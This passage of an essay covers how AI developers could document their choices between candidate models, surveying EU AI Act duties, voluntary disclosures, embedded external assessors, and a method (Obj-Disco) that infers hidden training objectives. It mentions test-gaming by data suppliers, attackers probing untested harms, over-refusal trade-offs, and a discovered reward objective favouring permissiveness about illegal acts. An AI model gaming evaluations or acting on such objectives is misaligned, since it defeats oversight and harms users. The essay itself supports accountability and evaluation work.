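Publishing the criteria may lead people to optimise for them instead of the qualities they are meant to measure. This changes little for a developer's own models, since the developer already knows the selection score and tunes towards it. Outsiders are a bigger concern, because a supplier of training data could imitate the test questions and an attacker could look for kinds of harm the tests leave out. A developer can reduce both risks by publishing the formula and weights while keeping the questions secret, and by describing gaps in safety testing only to people it trusts.

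A selection record could become one more form that people fill in and nobody reads. Developers could write that they had sought an "optimal balance", as PLaMo 2's developers did, and disclose nothing. They could also invent the reasons after making the choice. Raposo (2026) makes a broader charge in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, accusing the EU's AI Act as a whole of "overregulation and excessive demand on high-risk AI systems".

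Developers cannot fill the rows for the runner-up and the exchange rate with empty phrases, because those rows require numbers, and an assessor with access to the test results can check both. A developer can also prevent invented reasons by writing the selection rule before seeing the scores. The developers of Agaram did so, so readers could see which test they had waived. Neither measure guarantees that anyone will think harder about the trade-off, and there seems to be no direct evidence on whether selection records improve decisions.

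A project may involve hundreds of choices between data mixtures, reward weights and checkpoints. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, describes a similar burden for documents that set out how a model should behave. OpenAI's document has more than 30 principles, and Chan estimates that these can conflict in more than 800 pairs. The estimate may count each pair twice, since 30 principles make only 435 pairs, but even 435 explanations would be too many. Chan proposes documenting only the significant conflicts.

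Documenting only the large choices is riskier for model selection, because small losses add up. Suppose a developer records only choices that lower the score on some goal by at least one point. Twenty choices that each lower the refusal score by 0.3 points would reduce it by 6 points, and none would be recorded. It would be better to document the large choices individually and, with each release, report the total change on every goal since the previous one. Software can store the candidates' scores automatically, which leaves people to explain the weights, the omitted goals and any departure from the ranking.

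### What the law requires

The AI Act comes closest to requiring a selection record. Its rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025, and enforcement began in August 2026, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

*Annex XI* of the EU AI Act lists what providers of general-purpose AI models must document. The list includes "the key design choices including the rationale and assumptions made" and "what the model is designed to optimise for". Providers must also describe their validation data, including its size and how they selected it. For models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable ones, they must also document their evaluation criteria and metrics.

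A selection score is arguably part of what a model is optimised for, and picking the release version is arguably a key design choice. But Annex XI doesn't mention rejected candidates or the weights between goals, and it qualifies this item with "as applicable". A provider could probably comply by describing only the training algorithm and the loss it minimises.

Providers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. The code's *Model Documentation Form* has a field called "Decision rationale" for how and why the provider made key design choices, with a recommended length of 200 words. The sample record above would fit. Another field covers the training process and includes an example answer, in which the provider trains on human preferences "to align the model with human values and make it more useful". A provider that copied this answer would not have to explain which values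 it meant or what it did when they conflicted with usefulness.

The form in the code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) covers only the part of Annex XI that applies to all providers. A separate safety chapter covers evaluation strategies for models with systemic risk. Chan explains that signatories also commit in that chapter to describing how they intend a model to prioritise principles and instructions. For example, a rule against helping people obtain chemical or nuclear weapons leaves open whether the model may explain general facts about them, which could aid an attacker but also have educational value.

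Chan reads this commitment as covering significant effects on systemic risk, so it would often miss everyday trade-offs such as brevity against detail. A priority order also doesn't specify how much of one value to give up for another. A developer that puts safety above helpfulness may still have to decide how many needless refusals to accept for one fewer harmful answer. A description of intended behaviour does not show how closely the released candidate matches it, or whether a rejected candidate matched it better.

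Few people can read these documents. Under *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, providers give the technical documentation to the EU's AI Office and national authorities on request. Authorities must keep trade secrets confidential. The public gets a summary of the training content. Companies that build on the model get information about its capabilities and limitations but, under the form, not the decision rationale. Providers of open-source models don't have to produce the documentation unless their models pose systemic risk.

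The Act is more explicit about high-risk systems, which include AI in some regulated products. *Annex IV*, as the European Commission published it before amendments in July 2026, requires providers to document "any possible trade-off" in the technical solutions they adopt to meet the Act's requirements for such systems. This would cover a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but probably not one between flattery and user growth. Providers must also explain why their performance metrics are appropriate, report accuracy for specific groups of people, and keep test reports "dated and signed by the responsible persons".

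These duties would suit a case like Forde and colleagues' X-ray models, which had nearly equal overall scores but very different gaps between men and women. If such a hospital system counts as high-risk, its provider would have to report accuracy for each sex, though not for the models it rejected. None of this applies yet. Under amendments published on 24 July 2026, which the law firm Cuatrecasas describes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

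American state laws are narrower. California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a short report with each new model that includes its intended uses and their assessments of those risks. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also centre on safety frameworks and serious incidents. A choice between candidates 2 and 3 would probably matter under these laws only if it affected a catastrophic risk.

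### What developers disclose voluntarily

Developers of commercial models tend to publish their results and principles, but much less about how they chose between versions. Anthropic's system card for Sonnet 5 gives both harmless-response and over-refusal rates, so readers can work out what they would gain and lose by switching from Opus 4.8. But this comparison covers only finished products, not the versions of Sonnet 5 that Anthropic might have released instead.

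Published specifications vary in detail. Chan notes that OpenAI's Model Spec gives descriptions, examples and exceptions for its principles, and ranks them in a chain of command. An earlier version of Claude's constitution, Anthropic's equivalent, included an instruction to choose the response that most encourages "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", with no further detail. It also contained no principles on how independently a model should act, although a model's independence could affect the risk of losing control of it.

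After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had too little information about its changes. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to explain their known limitations. Users would then know what they might lose, but not what the company could have offered instead. OpenAI also wrote that the relative weighting of its reward signals shapes a model's behaviour, but did not give the weights.

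Researchers have proposed more systematic documents. In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues introduced model cards, which briefly summarise a model's intended uses and its performance for different groups. In 2022, Thomas Krendl Gilbert and co-authors, including Lambert, proposed reward reports, which would document what a reinforcement learning system optimises for and why, and would be updated as the system changes. A selection record could form part of a reward report. It would add the rejected candidates, without which readers cannot tell what developers gave up by choosing a particular balance.

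### Confidential disclosure to assessors

A developer that will not publish its selection records could still show them to outsiders who agree to protect confidential information. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final checkpoint. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that they need access much earlier in development. Apollo carries out such evaluations, so it has an interest in the answer, but the point clearly applies to selection, because an evaluator who receives only the selected model cannot compare it with the rejected candidates.

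In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. The evaluators see the evidence and share their reasoned conclusions about risk, which Anthropic describes as a way to be accountable for its decisions without publishing sensitive information. METR's task is to assess risk, not to review how Anthropic balances helpfulness against caution, but a team with that access could in principle examine selection records too.

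METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much may remain hidden. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said this was confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers know roughly where they have to rely on METR's judgement. An assessor of a selection record might similarly report that a company gave up a lot of helpfulness for a small gain in safety, without publishing the scores.

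OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but agrees that the terms fall short of the promise.

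Transluce's project is the most relevant of these because it concerns the tests themselves. The nonprofit says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its staff will spend six weeks, starting in early December, reviewing the scope and quality of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations. They can read selected evaluations and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs. A review of scope could reveal goals that no test covers, and that therefore have no weight in any score computed from the tests.

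The terms limit what the public will learn. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access, and can ask for redactions of non-public information. Transluce can report which requests OpenAI declined and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions. Transluce takes no payment. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full findings.

Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This rule would probably cover rejected candidates, since they are never released. The assessors could then tell the committee what OpenAI gave up by choosing one version over another, but could tell the public only about the chosen version.

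### What outsiders could check

Anyone with access to a released model can check part of a selection record. With 400 harmful prompts like the developer's own, an outsider could measure candidate 3's refusal rate to within about 4 points. The rejected candidates are harder to check, and leaving one out can make the trade-off look different. If the developer omitted candidate 2 from the sample record, candidate 4 would become the runner-up. Choosing candidate 3 would then appear to gain 10 points of helpfulness and lose 6 points of refusal, when candidate 2, the actual runner-up, was more helpful than candidate 3. Only someone who can see the stored checkpoints and test results could discover the omission.

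Researchers have also begun to infer objectives that nobody wrote down. Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, introduce Obj-Disco, which explains a training reward as a weighted list of objectives in ordinary language. It works as follows:

1. Collect answers to the same prompts from successive checkpoints of a training run.
2. Find the prompts on which the objectives identified so far predict the reward worst.
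3. Have a language model describe how the answers to those prompts change during training, for example by getting longer.
4. Pick the description that most improves the prediction. Keep it if several AI judges can score answers by it reliably and the scores follow a regular trend over the run.
5. Repeat until the list reaches the chosen length.

Chen and colleagues test a list of inferred objectives by training a new model on it and dividing that model's average score on the true reward by the original trained model's score. The ratio exceeded 90% in all their settings, which used models of 4 and 8 billion parameters and several open reward models. This means the list can replace the reward in training, but it may not contain the right objectives, because different objectives can produce similar behaviour and the ratio includes any reward the model would have earned without training.

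A harder test used a reward model meant to encourage helpfulness. In one trial, Obj-Disco found objectives for clear practical advice (weight 0.35) and longer answers (0.27). It also found one for "permissiveness in discussing illegal or unethical acts" (0.08), which a developer aiming for helpfulness might not have expected. Across 34 trials, Obj-Disco identified an undesirable objective 58.8% of the time. Checking a fixed list of 15 objectives identified one in 44.1% of trials, and showing a language model a random sample of answers never did.

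A single run would miss the problem about four times in ten. If runs were independent, at least one of three would find it 93% of the time, but using three runs would also produce more false alarms. People also had trouble recognising the objectives from examples. Participants saw sample answers chosen by Obj-Disco and picked the right objective from four options 39.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

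Obj-Disco also needs the reward scores and a series of checkpoints, which companies rarely share. With only the first and last checkpoints, it found serious misbehaviour in one of four trials, compared with three of four with the full series. An embedded assessor might get these files, but an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot would not.

Even with full access, the method recovers the reward used in training, not the score used for selection. The winning run's checkpoints do not show why the developer preferred that run to another. To work that out, an outsider needs the rejected candidates' scores and simple arithmetic. In the sample record, the choice of candidate 3 implies a helpfulness weight of at most 0.571. If the developer's next choice implied a weight between 0.50 and 0.70, a constant weight would have to lie between 0.50 and 0.571. If the next choice instead required a weight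 above 0.60, the outsider would know that the developer had changed the weights or had not followed a weighted sum of those two goals, and could ask why.
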